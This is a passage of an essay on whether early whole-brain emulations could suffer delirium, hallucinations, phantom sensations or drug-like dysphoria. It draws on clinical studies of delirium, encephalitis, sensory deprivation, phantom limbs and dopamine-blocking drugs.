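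*Electroencephalogram measured functional connectivity for delirium detection* says that 50% to 75% of cases of delirium go unrecognised in emergency departments and on medical wards, especially hypoactive cases. When hospital staff do notice delirium, they may treat whatever bothers them most. Hui, Bush and colleagues (2010), in *Neuroleptic Dose in the Management of Delirium in Patients with Advanced Cancer*, reviewed the records of 99 patients, apparently the same ones as in Bruera's study. Patients received higher doses of antipsychotics when their agitation or disorientation upset nurses more, but the dose had no clear relation to how distressed the patients themselves were.

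An engineer would be tempted to do the same. An emulation that screamed would get attention at once, but one that answered slowly in a flat voice might pass for an early version that needed more work, even if it believed that the people talking to it were planning to kill it.

### The patients who remember nothing

About two-thirds of Grover's 203 patients remembered nothing of their delirium. Few of them minded the gap in their memory, and most of those only mildly. The share of all patients who suffered during the delirium is about 30% if none of the patients who forgot it suffered, and 86% if they suffered as often as those who remembered.

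The higher figure is probably closer to the truth. Delirium disrupts attention and acetylcholine, both of which people need to form memories, so we should expect patients to forget the experience whether or not it was bad. Of the 132 who remembered nothing, 91 had been hyperactive, and agitated people usually seem distressed to those around them. The forgetting may also be incomplete. In the intensive care study by Wade and colleagues, patients who remembered little of their stay were more likely than others to have unwanted memories of it early on. But agitation doesn't prove misery, and some delirious people cheerfully pick at the bedclothes or talk to absent relatives.

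Nobody could interview the patients who never recovered, such as the 40 of the original 322 in the Indian study who died in hospital while still delirious. The same evidence would be missing for an emulation that its builders switched off before it became lucid.

### When one kind of receptor fails everywhere

In anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis, the immune system makes antibodies against the NMDA receptor, a protein that neurons need for learning and for sustaining activity. Glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter, opens these receptors. The antibodies make neurons pull the receptors in from their surface. The brain's wiring survives, but this one component works badly throughout the brain.

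Software could imitate this very well, because a model normally uses one set of constants for all receptors of a type. Magnesium partly blocks NMDA receptors, and a formula that modellers have used since 1990 gives the unblocked fraction as

B = 1 / (1 + (M / 3.57) × e^(−0.062V))

where M is the magnesium concentration in millimolar and V is the cell's voltage in millivolts. At −40 millivolts, B is 0.23 if M is 1 and 0.13 if M is 2. Someone who typed 2 instead of 1 would therefore cut the current through every NMDA receptor in the brain by 43%, at least at that voltage.

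In 2008 Josep Dalmau and his colleagues described 100 patients with the disease, most of them young women. In every case the illness began with psychiatric symptoms or memory problems. Typically the patient becomes anxious, sleepless and paranoid over a few days, and may see things that aren't there. Later, 76 had seizures and 88 became unresponsive or less conscious. Three-quarters eventually recovered fully or were left with mild problems.

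Survivors usually can't remember most of the illness. For her memoir *Brain on Fire*, the American journalist Susannah Cahalan had to reconstruct her month in hospital from medical records, hospital videos and her family's accounts. The early stage is clearly distressing, since patients say so while it is happening. The later, unresponsive stage is much harder to judge, because some people who can't respond are still aware.

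Dalmau's group later reported that the symptoms tend to resolve in reverse order. As treatment removes the antibodies, patients wake from coma, start to follow simple commands, and may go through the frightening agitation and psychosis a second time before their judgement and social behaviour return.

### The descent into coma

Liver failure produces a slower and more orderly decline. A healthy liver turns ammonia, a waste product of digestion, into harmless urea. If it can't, ammonia reaches the brain, where it upsets the glia and the signalling between neurons. Doctors grade the result, called hepatic encephalopathy, by what they can observe:

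| Grade | Typical signs |
|---|---|
| 1 | Short attention span, trouble with sums, disturbed sleep, euphoria or anxiety |
| 2 | Lethargy, uncertainty about the date, personality change, inappropriate behaviour |
| 3 | Great drowsiness, confusion, no idea of the place, bizarre behaviour |
| 4 | Coma |

Relatives often notice grade 1 hepatic encephalopathy when the patient doesn't. Grades 2 and 3 look much like delirium, but there is less evidence about how they feel to patients than there is about delirium in cancer patients. Four of the studies that Boord and colleagues reviewed were of candidates for liver transplants. In the largest of the four, 46 of 247 candidates were delirious, and their brain rhythms were abnormal more often than the other candidates'.

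Patients with more ammonia in their blood are generally in a worse state, but levels overlap so much between grades that doctors can't tell the grade from a blood test. Some people at grade 1 have more ammonia than others in a coma. So although each patient declines gradually, no fixed concentration marks the point where confusion begins or consciousness ends.

### How large does the error have to be?

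Cooling gives the most useful estimate, because it slows every neuron. People tend to become confused at a body temperature of around 33 °C and lose consciousness at around 28 °C. With a Q10 of 3, channels run 36% too slowly at 33 °C and 63% too slowly at 28 °C. Heatstroke involves confusion above 40 °C, and at 40 °C channels would run 39% too fast. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that confusion starts when channels run a little over a third too fast or too slowly, and unconsciousness when they run nearly two-thirds too slowly.

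Hypothermia and heatstroke are only a guide to the effects of wrong speeds in an emulation, because cold also slows the heart and heatstroke causes inflammation. An emulator might set the wrong speed for the ion channels and the right one for the synapses, and this mismatch could be worse than slowing both. Severe hypothermia also does not feel like a typical global disturbance, since people with it often seem apathetic and some take off their clothes.

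A fall of only 10 to 15% in blood sodium can confuse a patient, and a somewhat larger one can cause seizures and coma if it happens within a day or two. But low sodium does most of its harm by making brain cells swell inside the skull, and simulated cells won't swell unless somebody programs them to. If sodium falls slowly, a patient's brain cells have time to adapt and the patient may hardly notice. An emulation with fixed settings can't adapt, so it might stay confused for as long as it ran.

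How much error a brain can tolerate also depends on what else is wrong with it. A bladder infection that leaves a 25-year-old clear-headed can make an 85-year-old delirious. Meza Monge and colleagues report that 10–15% of patients become delirious after general surgery, compared with 30–65% in high-risk groups, such as people having emergency hip repairs. An early emulation with thousands of lost synapses would be more like the 85-year-old, so a healthy young brain is the wrong standard for Sandberg and Bostrom's test of tolerable noise.

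### An emulation that gets better slowly

People are thus often confused, frightened or deluded when their brain function is in the middle range between normal and coma. An emulation that started out badly wrong and improved with each version would have to pass through this range, unless its builders could skip it.

How long that takes depends mainly on the width of the range. Suppose each version has 10% less error than the one before. The number of versions in the middle range is then

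ln(E_coma / E_confusion) / ln(1 / 0.9)

where the two E's are the errors at which consciousness fails and confusion starts. The estimates from cooling (63% and 36%) give about five versions. Ketamine, an anaesthetic that blocks NMDA receptors, suggests more. A slow dose of half a milligram per kilogram makes people feel detached and can make them confused or suspicious, and a quick dose of one to two milligrams per kilogram makes them unconscious. If error behaves like dose, the ratio of two to four gives roughly seven to thirteen versions. The size of the original error doesn't affect the result, so a better first scan would only help if it got the emulation to the near side of the range, or most of the way across it, straight away.

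The count probably understates the problem. By this argument, the first version that wakes up and speaks will probably be delirious, but it will also be the project's most exciting result so far. Its builders will want to run it for longer, show it to people and make copies to test different fixes. Progress may also stall at that stage, because large errors are usually the easiest to find and the remaining ones will be harder. A project could run out of money or ideas when its emulation can hold a conversation for only a few minutes before losing track of it.

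Someone might object that an emulation can't have delirium without the chemistry behind it. If the trouble lies in acetylcholine, a model that leaves out neuromodulators has no acetylcholine to run short of. But leaving out its effects altogether could be like a permanent dose of scopolamine, unless the builders fixed them at a normal waking level. And if the trouble lies in weak communication between regions, any model with long-range connections could have it. The objection is strongest for crude models, which are also the ones least likely to feel anything. (Changing a neuromodulator can also make people miserable without confusing them, as some drugs do.)

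The builders could shorten any period of delirium by tuning small pieces of the model separately and running the whole brain only when they expected its errors to be small. Some risk would remain, because delirium seems to be partly a failure of regions to work together, which tests of single regions can't detect. The builders could also test each version in short runs, but a person with delirium can be lucid for an hour, so one good conversation would be weak evidence that the emulation wasn't delirious.

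Doctors check for delirium with simple tests of attention, such as asking the patient to recite the months backwards. An emulation that can speak could take the same tests. The testers should repeat them at different times, and ask whether the emulation is frightened or thinks anyone means it harm. They should ask during the run, because a later, improved version may not remember it.

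## Hallucinations and phantom sensations from missing input

An emulation that passed every test of attention could still see people who weren't there if its simulated senses were missing or sent garbled signals. Living people who lose sensory input through disease, surgery or experiments often hallucinate or feel phantom sensations. Unlike delirious patients, most of them think clearly, so they can say how much these experiences bother them.

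### Seeing things after losing sight

Around 1760 the Genevan naturalist Charles Bonnet described how his grandfather, who was 87 and nearly blind, saw faces, birds, carriages and buildings that he knew weren't real. Doctors now call this Charles Bonnet syndrome. *Prevalence of Charles Bonnet syndrome in low vision* (Subhi et al., 2022) pooled the available studies and found it in about one in five people with poor sight.

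*Visual hallucinations in psychologically normal people* (Teunisse, Cruysberg and colleagues, 1996) reported on 505 patients at a Dutch low-vision clinic, 60 of whom (12%) had Charles Bonnet syndrome. Most of the 60 saw people, and many saw animals, plants or buildings. One saw two miniature policemen leading a tiny villain to a prison van. All 60 understood that they were hallucinating, though 11 had occasionally been fooled for a moment. One woman complained in midwinter about a farmer who had left his cows out in the cold, until her maid told her that the meadow was empty.

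Seventeen of the 60 patients (28%) suffered from their hallucinations and wanted them to stop, but only six were distressed enough to consider medication. During the hallucinations, 19 patients had mainly negative reactions, usually anxiety, while 22 felt little or nothing, 11 had mixed feelings and 8 were pleased or amused.

Later studies mostly agree on the share of people who are distressed. For *Negative outcome Charles Bonnet Syndrome*, Cox and ffytche (2014) sent questionnaires to 4,000 members of a British charity for people with macular disease. According to domain-b's *Visual hallucinations more common than previously thought* (2014), 492 people described hallucinations, 32% of them found the hallucinations mainly unpleasant, and 80% had had them for five years or more. Brucki, Takada and Nitrini (2009), in *Charles Bonnet Syndrome*, report that hallucinations disturbed five of six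 patients, but those six had come to a memory clinic, which probably attracts the most worried people.

Much of the distress comes from what people think the hallucinations mean. *It Is All One-Sided*, a 2025 paper on the syndrome, notes that patients who don't know the cause often fear that they are going mad and hide their symptoms. All of Teunisse's 60 patients were glad to learn that they weren't mentally ill. Of the 16 who had told a doctor, only one had received the right diagnosis. Builders could warn an emulation in advance, which would probably prevent a lot of fear. But an emulation with no working senses couldn't receive the explanation or ask anyone whether what it perceived was real.

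### Blindfolds and silent rooms

In *Visual Hallucinations During Prolonged Blindfolding in Sighted Subjects*, Merabet, Maguire and colleagues (2004) blindfolded 13 healthy volunteers for 96 hours. Ten reported hallucinations, usually starting within the first two days, while none of 18 volunteers without blindfolds did. One woman saw sunsets so bright she could barely look at them. Most found the hallucinations pleasant or amusing, and they were frightening or intrusive enough to get in the way in only two cases. A woman who knew she was standing in front of a mirror saw a green face with big eyes, which badly frightened her. Nobody reported hallucinations while learning Braille by touch, which suggests that one good sense can partly make up for a missing one.

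Older patients did worse in an earlier study described by Merabet and colleagues, in which 21 people wore eye patches for three days after surgery. Only three had visual hallucinations, but 18 had changes in behavior, including anxiety and delusions. The study didn't control for medication, and some patients may simply have been delirious.

Silence has a similar effect. In 1953 Morris Heller and Moe Bergman put 80 people with normal hearing in a soundproof room, and 94% heard ringing, buzzing or other noises within minutes. In later repeats, around two-thirds did. Hardly anyone minds this for a few minutes, and some people pay for sessions in dark, silent flotation tanks.

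Longer and broader sensory deprivation is much less pleasant. In the 1950s, psychologists at McGill University in Montreal paid students to lie in bed all day wearing translucent goggles and gloves while a steady hum played. Many had visions, and few could stand it for more than two or three days. Unlike these students, who were allowed to leave, an emulation couldn't end the deprivation by itself.

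### Tinnitus

Tinnitus is a ringing, hissing or buzzing with no outside source. *Tinnitus Prevalence in the Adult Population* found it in 26% of 4,942 people in Germany, and in 11 of the 14 who had severe hearing loss. *A Systematic Review on the Genetic Contribution to Tinnitus* averaged 14 studies and found a prevalence of 27%, with 21% of those affected calling it annoying. Multiplying these two figures suggests that about 6% of the population has annoying tinnitus.

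Tinnitus can be serious for this minority. *Exploring the therapeutic potential of bimodal stimulation for tinnitus* cites a study that linked annoying tinnitus to depressed mood and suicidal thoughts even after accounting for other factors. *Auditory Neural Plasticity in Tinnitus Mechanisms and Management* reports that about 25% of people with tinnitus have anxiety and about 25% have depression. Anxious people may notice tinnitus more, so these figures don't show how much of the distress comes from the noise. Still, a constant noise that nobody else can hear is a plausible early fault in an emulation with badly simulated ears.

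### How a network without input starts to make images

The leading explanation for many of these sensations is homeostatic plasticity, the same rise in excitability after lost input that may contribute to central pain. A neuron seems to track its own activity through its calcium level. If its activity stays too low, over hours to days it can strengthen all its incoming synapses by the same factor or change the ion channels in its membrane so that it fires more readily. This keeps neurons' activity within a useful range as their connections change, but it can overshoot if the input is permanently lost.

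Reichert, Seriès and Storkey (2013), in *Charles Bonnet Syndrome*, built the first computational model of the syndrome on this idea. They used a deep Boltzmann machine, a network with one layer that holds an image and three hidden layers above it. Each unit is either on or off, and the units in neighbouring layers influence one another in both directions. A hidden unit switches on with probability

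p = 1 / (1 + e^−(z + b))

where z is the total input from the units it is connected to and b is its bias, which sets how excitable it is. The researchers trained one network on 60,000 handwritten digits and another on 60,000 pictures of squares and triangles. Training adjusted the connections until the network could produce such pictures itself as well as respond to them.

They then froze the connections and let only the biases change. Each unit had a target, its average activity during normal viewing, and after every round of tests its bias moved by

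change in b = η × (target − recent average)

where η is a small constant. The rule is purely local, since no unit has any information about what the network is looking at.

For example, suppose a unit has a bias of −4.2 and normally gets an input of +2, so it is on 10% of the time. Without that input, it is on only 1.5% of the time. The rule then raises the bias to −2.2, and the unit is on 10% of the time again with no input.

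To find out what the network was representing, Reichert and colleagues took the state of a hidden layer and ran it backwards through a copy of the network to get a picture. They tried several kinds of faulty input:

| What the network received | What it came to represent |
|---|---|
| Pictures with 65% of the pixels blacked out | Poor versions of the right object, then nearly normal ones as the biases adapted |
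| Nothing | Nothing for a while, then suddenly clear digits or shapes |
| Random white dots on 10% of the pixels | Digits or shapes, after less adaptation than with no input |
| One unchanging picture | That picture, then other objects that weren't there |
| Pictures with the top half blanked | Objects in the missing half too, mostly small ones that fitted there |

The adaptation rule that helped the network recover damaged pictures also made it hallucinate when there was nothing left to recover. It hallucinated digits rather than random specks because its connections still held what it had learned. Units that had often been active together still excited one another, so once they were excitable enough, a few of them could activate the rest. This also explains why the hallucinations appeared suddenly after a quiet period, as they do in some patients who lose their sight abruptly.

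A network whose top hidden layer was removed before training couldn't learn whole objects, so it couldn't hallucinate them. That fits the evidence that patients need an intact visual association cortex, the higher visual areas that deal with objects, to have complex hallucinations. An emulation that covered only the earliest visual areas would see at most flashes and patterns, if it saw anything.

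The model is much simpler than a cortex. Its images are tiny and black and white, its units don't spike, and it was meant to reproduce the syndrome's features only roughly. It shows that homeostatic plasticity could be enough to produce organised images when input is missing, but not that this happens in patients. It also does little to explain why four in five people with poor sight don't get the syndrome. Reichert and colleagues suggest that people may differ in how far their neurons can adapt.

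### An emulation that cannot adapt

If Reichert's model is right, an emulation whose neurons had fixed excitability would never leave the quiet period that follows the loss of input. A person who lost their sight might start hallucinating strangers within days, while the emulation's visual cortex would remain mostly inactive. Many brain models leave out homeostatic plasticity, the mechanism that adjusts excitability, so early emulations may more often stay quiet than hallucinate. The absence of hallucinations in a blind emulation might therefore be due to this missing mechanism, and wouldn't show that the emulation is doing well.

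But an emulation with fixed settings could still have phantom sensations, because some effects of deprivation start far too quickly for homeostatic plasticity to cause them. *Neurophenomenology of induced and natural synaesthesia* reports an experiment in which sounds made 57% of sighted people see flashes or patterns after five minutes without sight. *Short-term visual deprivation reduces interference effects of task-irrelevant facial expressions* describes another in which 45 minutes without sight made it easier to produce flashes by stimulating the visual cortex with magnetic pulses. The missing input probably unmasks existing connections, for instance by reducing inhibition, and an accurate copy would include those connections.

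The builders could also cause hallucinations through the same kind of calibration that could over-amplify signals in the thalamus. If they tuned an emulation without eyes until its visual cortex was as active as a sighted person's, they would repeat Reichert's experiment with blank input, even if the finished emulation could not adjust itself.

An emulation tuned like this could have a second problem when it was given visual input. The unit in the example above, with its bias now at −2.2, would be on 45% of the time once its usual input returned, 4.5 times as often as it should be. Builders who add senses one at a time would have to retune everything that had adapted to their absence.

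If the emulation does include homeostatic plasticity, running it faster would bring on hallucinations sooner, as it would chronic pain. Merabet's volunteers typically took about a day to start hallucinating, which would pass in about 15 minutes at a hundred times real speed.

### Phantom limbs

Nearly everyone who loses an arm or leg still feels it, at least for a time. These phantom limbs can itch, tingle or seem to move, and they often hurt. Limakatso, Bedwell and colleagues (2020), in *The prevalence and risk factors for phantom limb pain*, pooled studies published between 1980 and 2019 and estimated that 64% of people with amputations have pain in the missing limb. The same group's later telephone survey in South Africa, published under the same title, found 72%. Schwingler, Moman and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of postamputation pain and its subtypes*, warn that results vary a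 great deal between studies, so the pooled rates are only a rough guide. Still, a far higher share of people suffer than with Charles Bonnet syndrome or tinnitus.

Neuroscientists have argued for decades about why phantom limb pain occurs. In the primary sensory cortex's map of the body, the hand area lies next to the face area. In experiments on monkeys that had lost feeling in an arm, the hand area had begun to respond to touch on the face. In 1995 Herta Flor and her colleagues reported a similar shift in 13 people with arm amputations, whose phantom pain was worse the further the lip area had moved into the hand area. This suggested that the reorganisation causes the pain and that therapy should try to reverse it.

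Other researchers think the brain's map of a missing hand survives. In 2013, Tamar Makin and her colleagues reported that people with worse phantom pain had more activity in the old hand area when they moved the phantom hand. Kikkert, Kolasinski and colleagues (2016), in *Revealing the neural fingerprints of a missing hand*, found a separate area for each missing finger even decades after amputation. All these studies compared amputees with other people, so nobody knew what the amputees' own maps had looked like before amputation.

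For *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues, 2025), Makin's group spent seven years recruiting people who were about to lose an arm, and followed three of them, for six months, eighteen months and five years after surgery. The group scanned them before and after surgery while they moved each finger (afterwards, each phantom finger) and pursed their lips. The activity patterns for each finger before surgery and six months after it were similar, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.91. A program trained on the scans from before surgery to tell the fingers apart could still do so from the phantom movements. The brain area that responded to the lips had not spread into the hand's area. Results were much the same in 26 people who had lost an arm 23.5 years earlier on average.

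This is strong evidence against the face taking over much of the hand area, at least in adults. It is weaker evidence about pain, because three people are too few to show whether pain goes with any change in the map. Schone and colleagues also report no sign of homeostatic plasticity, not even a subtle one, which counts against explaining phantom limbs the way Reichert explains hallucinations. But they measured how much activity rose above its resting level when people moved, so they could have missed neurons that had become more active at rest. The hand area may also have had little to compensate for. Schone and colleagues suggest that signals from elsewhere in the brain, such as those that accompany commands to move, maintain the map without the hand.

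The dispute matters for an emulation without a body. If phantom pain comes from reorganisation, it takes time to develop and requires connections that can change, so a model with fixed connections would not develop it. If the brain's map of the body persists, the scan copies it, and the emulation could feel a phantom body from the moment it tried to move. The 2025 results make a phantom body much more likely, but not necessarily a painful one.

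### Missing input or wrong input?

After an amputation, the cut ends of the limb's nerves stay in the stump, where they can form neuromas, tangled growths that fire on their own or at a light touch. *Prevalence of residual limb pain and neuromas after upper extremity amputation* (List, Klieverik and colleagues, 2025) reports stump pain in 58% and painful neuromas in 22% of people who had lost an arm or hand. The South African survey found that stump pain made phantom pain more likely. So did long-lasting pain before the operation, which is worrying for emulations of people whose last illness was painful.

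An amputee's brain still receives input from the missing limb's nerves, but the input is wrong. In 2014 Apostol Vaso and colleagues injected local anaesthetic near the point where the nerves from the leg enter the spinal cord, and the phantom pain quickly stopped until the drug wore off. If the pain came from a lack of input, blocking what was left should have made it worse. There is some evidence the other way, since spinal anaesthesia has occasionally set off phantom pain. But anaesthetising a healthy person's arm often gives them a phantom arm that usually doesn't hurt.

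Motion sickness shows that conflicting sensory signals can cause more discomfort than missing ones. People feel sick when their eyes and inner ears give different information about how they are moving, as on a boat or in a virtual-reality headset with a slight lag. People whose inner ears have stopped working hardly ever get motion sick. An emulation that included the brainstem, and whose simulated inner ear ran a tenth of a second behind its simulated eyes, might feel seasick whenever it turned its head. With no inner-ear signals at all, it would be unsteady but probably not nauseous.

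Vision and hearing fit the pattern less neatly. Charles Bonnet hallucinations tend to stop when people lose their sight completely, and Reichert's network hallucinated after less adaptation when it received random dots than when it received nothing. In the German tinnitus study, three of the seven people with complete hearing loss had tinnitus, compared with 11 of the 14 with severe loss, though these numbers are very small. But most of the blindfolded volunteers hallucinated, and they were all in total darkness. Darkness isn't quite the same as missing input, however, because the eye's nerve cells keep firing in the dark.

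Wrong input therefore seems likelier than missing input to cause distress. About one in five people with poor sight have hallucinations, and three-tenths of those find them distressing. That is about 6% overall, close to the figure for annoying tinnitus in the general population, while around two-thirds of amputees have phantom pain. The comparison is rough because pain, unlike a vision of a hat, is unpleasant by nature. But that is also a reason to worry most about wrong signals on the channels for pain, breathing, nausea and temperature, where even a constant value can be horrible. A pain fibre stuck at its maximum is likely to be worse than any amount of random noise in the eyes.

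Missing input will probably be the more common fault, though, and builders could cause it without realising. The obvious way to represent a dark, silent room in software is to send no spikes at all. But many auditory nerve fibres fire dozens of times a second in complete silence, so an emulation that received no spikes would be like someone whose nerves had been cut. Feeding each simulated nerve its normal resting activity would take little computing power, and would be safer than guessing what a working eye or stomach might send. The emulation would still be in conditions much like the McGill students' room, so the builders shouldn't leave it there for long.

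## Wrong neuromodulator settings and drug-induced misery

An emulation could have working senses, clear thoughts and normal-looking activity and still feel dreadful. Neuromodulators strongly affect how people feel. A connectome doesn't show how much dopamine or serotonin a brain was releasing or how strongly its neurons responded, so the builders will have to choose those settings. Drugs that change them in healthy people give some idea of what a bad choice might feel like.

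### One circuit, many rhythms

Much of the evidence that wiring does not determine these settings comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives the muscles crabs and lobsters use to grind and filter food in their stomachs. When neuroscientist Eve Marder's group and others applied different neuromodulators to the ganglion, the same neurons with the same connections produced different rhythms. In 1999 Dawn Blitz, Marder and their colleagues reported that crab neurons that release the same neuropeptide, proctolin, could each trigger a different rhythm in the same network.

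Part of the mechanism is simple. Several modulators, including proctolin, open the same channels in a neuron's membrane, which adds a current

I = g × m(V) × (V − E)

where V is the cell's voltage, m(V) is the fraction of channels open at that voltage, E is the voltage at which the current stops, and g depends on how much modulator is present. *Mutual Suppression of Proximal and Distal Axonal Spike Initiation* describes a model of the ganglion's pacemaker that runs fast or slow depending on the strength of this current. Under an electron microscope, the fast and slow versions would have the same wiring.

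Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) give a reason to doubt that the builders could work backwards from recorded activity to the right settings. They reduced the ganglion's main rhythm-making circuit to three model neurons joined by seven synapses. Each synapse had five or six possible strengths, and each neuron came in five or six versions with different mixtures of channels. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations. Of these, 452,516 (about one in 45) produced a rhythm within the normal range of 99 real lobsters on 15 measurements, such as the length of each neuron's burst.

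Those successful circuits had very different internal properties. Six of the seven synapses could each have any strength the team tried, from zero to strong enough to almost determine the receiving cell's voltage. Circuits with identical synapses could also produce quite different rhythms if their neurons had different channels.

Thomas Nowotny and Mikhail Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether searching a database of models can show that real animals are built with such varied parameters. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010), in *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, tested the idea by electronically connecting living crab neurons to a model neuron. The living cells varied a great deal, but the team could get similar rhythms from them by adjusting the artificial connections and one added current. The dispute about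 animals matters less for emulation than it seems to, because many settings fit the same recordings, whichever ones real animals use.

Two circuits that behave alike in one chemical state can behave differently in another. When Marder's group applied serotonin to pairs of crab neurons with various artificial connections in 2009, the rhythm sped up on average, but some pairs slowed down. An emulation tuned to recordings of a calm person might therefore match that person while calm but respond quite differently from the person once its modulators changed. Prinz and colleagues suggest that requiring a model to work under several modulators might rule out many wrong parameter sets. The builders would then need recordings of the same person in many states, including fear and pain, and they are unlikely to have them.

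Neurons' own ion channels may also matter more than their synapses, and the electron microscopy used to map a connectome barely reveals them. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, a 2025 study, extends the Prinz model by giving every cell a modulator-activated current. In this model, the rhythm survives changes in the synapses better than changes in the channels.

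### What it means to leave dopamine out

Zanichelli and colleagues find that most brain models omit neuromodulators. They grade models on a scale that runs from no modulators, through a single one such as dopamine, to several systems that interact and regulate one another. The worm *C. elegans* has only 300 neurons but more than 300 neuropeptides, and no simulation of it includes them. When researchers activated the worm's neurons one at a time and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of cells, the signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because some travelled outside the synapses. Neuromodulator settings are also hard to measure in a living brain, because the available sensors detect only a small fraction of its hundreds of modulators.

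Leaving out dopamine, like leaving out acetylcholine, could act like a permanent dose of a blocking drug. Builders would leave it out if they took the properties of neurons from tissue slices that contain no dopamine and did not add any. If they instead tuned the emulation to recordings of someone awake, its dopamine level would be roughly normal but constant, whatever happened to it. No drug quite reproduces a constant level, but several drugs block dopamine receptors, and people have described what taking them is like.

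### Five milligrams of haloperidol

Haloperidol treats psychosis mainly by blocking dopamine receptors. In *Haloperidol in Normals*, Belmaker and Wald (1977) describe how each of them reacted to a 5-milligram injection. Within ten minutes they were thinking and moving slowly, and they felt profoundly restless inside. They were severely anxious but not sleepy. Neither felt able to read, make phone calls or do housework on his own initiative, although both could if someone demanded it. They were off work for more than 36 hours.

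Doctors call this restlessness akathisia. Some people with it pace or rock, which may bring a little relief, but an emulation without a body couldn't do either. According to *Akathisia after chronic usage of synthetic cathinones*, between 15% and 35% of patients with schizophrenia have it. Akathisia can also occur without drugs. Doctors described it in 1901, half a century before antipsychotic drugs, and Parkinson's disease can cause it.

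Studies of healthy volunteers are better evidence of a drug's effects than studies of patients, which can't easily separate them from the effects of the illness. *Efficacy of olanzapine long-acting injection in patients with acutely exacerbated schizophrenia* gives akathisia rates of 46% and 34% for haloperidol in two older trials. In the first trial, 23% of the patients on placebo also had akathisia.

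In *Antipsychotic drug-induced dysphoria* (King, Burke and Lucas, 1995), 51 volunteers in two groups took 5 milligrams of haloperidol by mouth. About 40% developed dysphoria, an unpleasant mood, but the investigators detected akathisia in only 8% of the first group and 16% of the second. Almost half of the volunteers dropped out, mostly because of side effects. They said things like "I need to go home". There was no placebo group, but the complaints started about three hours after the dose in both groups.

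Healy and Farquhar (1998), in *Immediate Effects of Droperidol*, did include a placebo. They gave 20 hospital staff and university researchers 5 milligrams of droperidol, which also blocks dopamine receptors, and gave others a placebo or the sedative lorazepam. All 20 on droperidol became restless and 11 became dysphoric, while nobody in the other two groups had a bad experience apart from some sedation. Some of those on droperidol found it too difficult to get a sandwich from a vending machine. One burst into tears within an hour, and four, none with any history of psychiatric treatment, had suicidal thoughts. Three were still unwell a week later. Much of this evidence comes from interviews in the following weeks, so some volunteers may have remembered the experience as worse than it was, but that would not easily explain the contrast with the placebo group.

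Dopamine signals may have to be far weaker than normal before they cause misery. Volunteers injected with only 0.5 or 1 milligram of haloperidol felt no different overall from those injected with salt water, although the drug clearly changed their scores on psychological tests. In 2000 the psychiatrist Shitij Kapur and his colleagues scanned the brains of patients taking haloperidol. Movement side effects, a category that includes akathisia, became much more likely once the drug occupied more than about 78% of one type of dopamine receptor, leaving 22% free. If that carries over to emulations, one with dopamine signals at half strength would probably be all right, while one at a fifth of normal strength could suffer. Leaving dopamine out entirely would be far past that threshold.

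The receptors that haloperidol blocks are densest in the striatum, a structure deep beneath the cortex that helps to start movements and motivate people. An emulation of the cortex alone would have no striatum, so it would probably not feel the restlessness that the drug can cause.

### Kappa agonists and opioid withdrawal

Opioids act on several kinds of receptor, with different effects on mood. *The Pharmacology of Visual Hallucinations in Synucleinopathies* notes that activating the mu receptor, morphine's main target, causes euphoria and activating the delta receptor relieves anxiety. Activating the kappa receptor is associated with worse effects on mood.

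Much of that reputation goes back to a 1986 paper by Andreas Pfeiffer and his colleagues. They gave male volunteers a drug that activates kappa receptors, and it caused low mood and distorted perception, more strongly at higher doses. Naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, reversed the effects. The mirror image of the drug's molecule, which doesn't act on opioid receptors, had no such effects. The team concluded that the brain has opposed opioid systems, one for good feelings and one for bad.

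*Kappa opioid receptor control of motivated behavior revisited*, a 2025 review, argues that later writers have read too much into this experiment. It points out that the experiment had no placebo condition and found no effect on overall mood, and that the drug also binds strongly to mu receptors. Other drugs made people miserable only at high doses. Enadoline, for example, did so at a dose that only two volunteers received, and people tolerated half that dose well.

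The review is right that activating kappa receptors doesn't simply cause misery, but Pfeiffer's experiment isn't the only evidence that it can. Kumor, Haertzen and colleagues (1986) compared ketocyclazocine, another drug thought to act on kappa receptors, with morphine and a placebo in ten people who used drugs. Ketocyclazocine made them dysphoric and gave them no euphoria. Butelman and Kreek (2015) explain in *Salvinorin A, a kappa-opioid receptor agonist hallucinogen* that the kappa system counteracts dopamine, and that activating it can make animals avoid a situation and lose interest in rewards. Too much kappa activity in an emulation might therefore feel somewhat like too little dopamine, at least if the error were large.

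When someone takes heroin or morphine for weeks, their neurons adapt to it, and stopping the drug causes withdrawal. Suppose the drug halves the firing of certain cells and they become twice as excitable to compensate. They fire normally while the drug is present and at twice the normal rate when it is gone. Something like this happens in the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of brainstem cells that supplies the brain with noradrenaline. People in withdrawal sweat, ache, can't sleep and feel anxious and wretched. After heroin, withdrawal usually starts within a day, is worst on the second or third, and mostly passes within a week or so. A dose of naloxone can bring it on in minutes.

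Many people die while taking morphine. A brain scan might not show that their neurons had adapted to the drug, but recordings from their last weeks would reflect the adaptation, and the builders would use those recordings to tune the emulation. If they set its opioid signals to the level of a healthy person, it could wake up in withdrawal. If the settings were fixed, the withdrawal would never pass. Simulating the morphine would relieve the withdrawal, but the builders would need to check the medical notes to know that the person had been taking the drug.

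### Despair within five seconds

Drugs spread through the whole brain, so they can't show how small a disturbance is enough to cause misery. A case published in 1999 by Boulos-Paul Bejjani and his colleagues in Paris gives a better idea. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in the brain of a 65-year-old woman to treat her Parkinson's disease. Each electrode had several contacts, and the doctors were testing which ones helped. Within five seconds of their switching on the lowest contact on the left, her face showed profound sadness. She began to cry and said, "I'm falling down in my head, I no longer wish to live" (quoted in Psychiatric Times). She was alert throughout and said that she wasn't in pain. She had no history of depression.

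The doctors turned off the current after about seven minutes, and the despair lifted in less than 90 seconds. For the next few minutes the patient was unusually cheerful, laughing and joking with the examiner. The electrode contact lay in the substantia nigra, which contains many of the brain's dopamine neurons. The current may have disturbed those cells or fibres passing through the area, and one case isn't enough to tell which.

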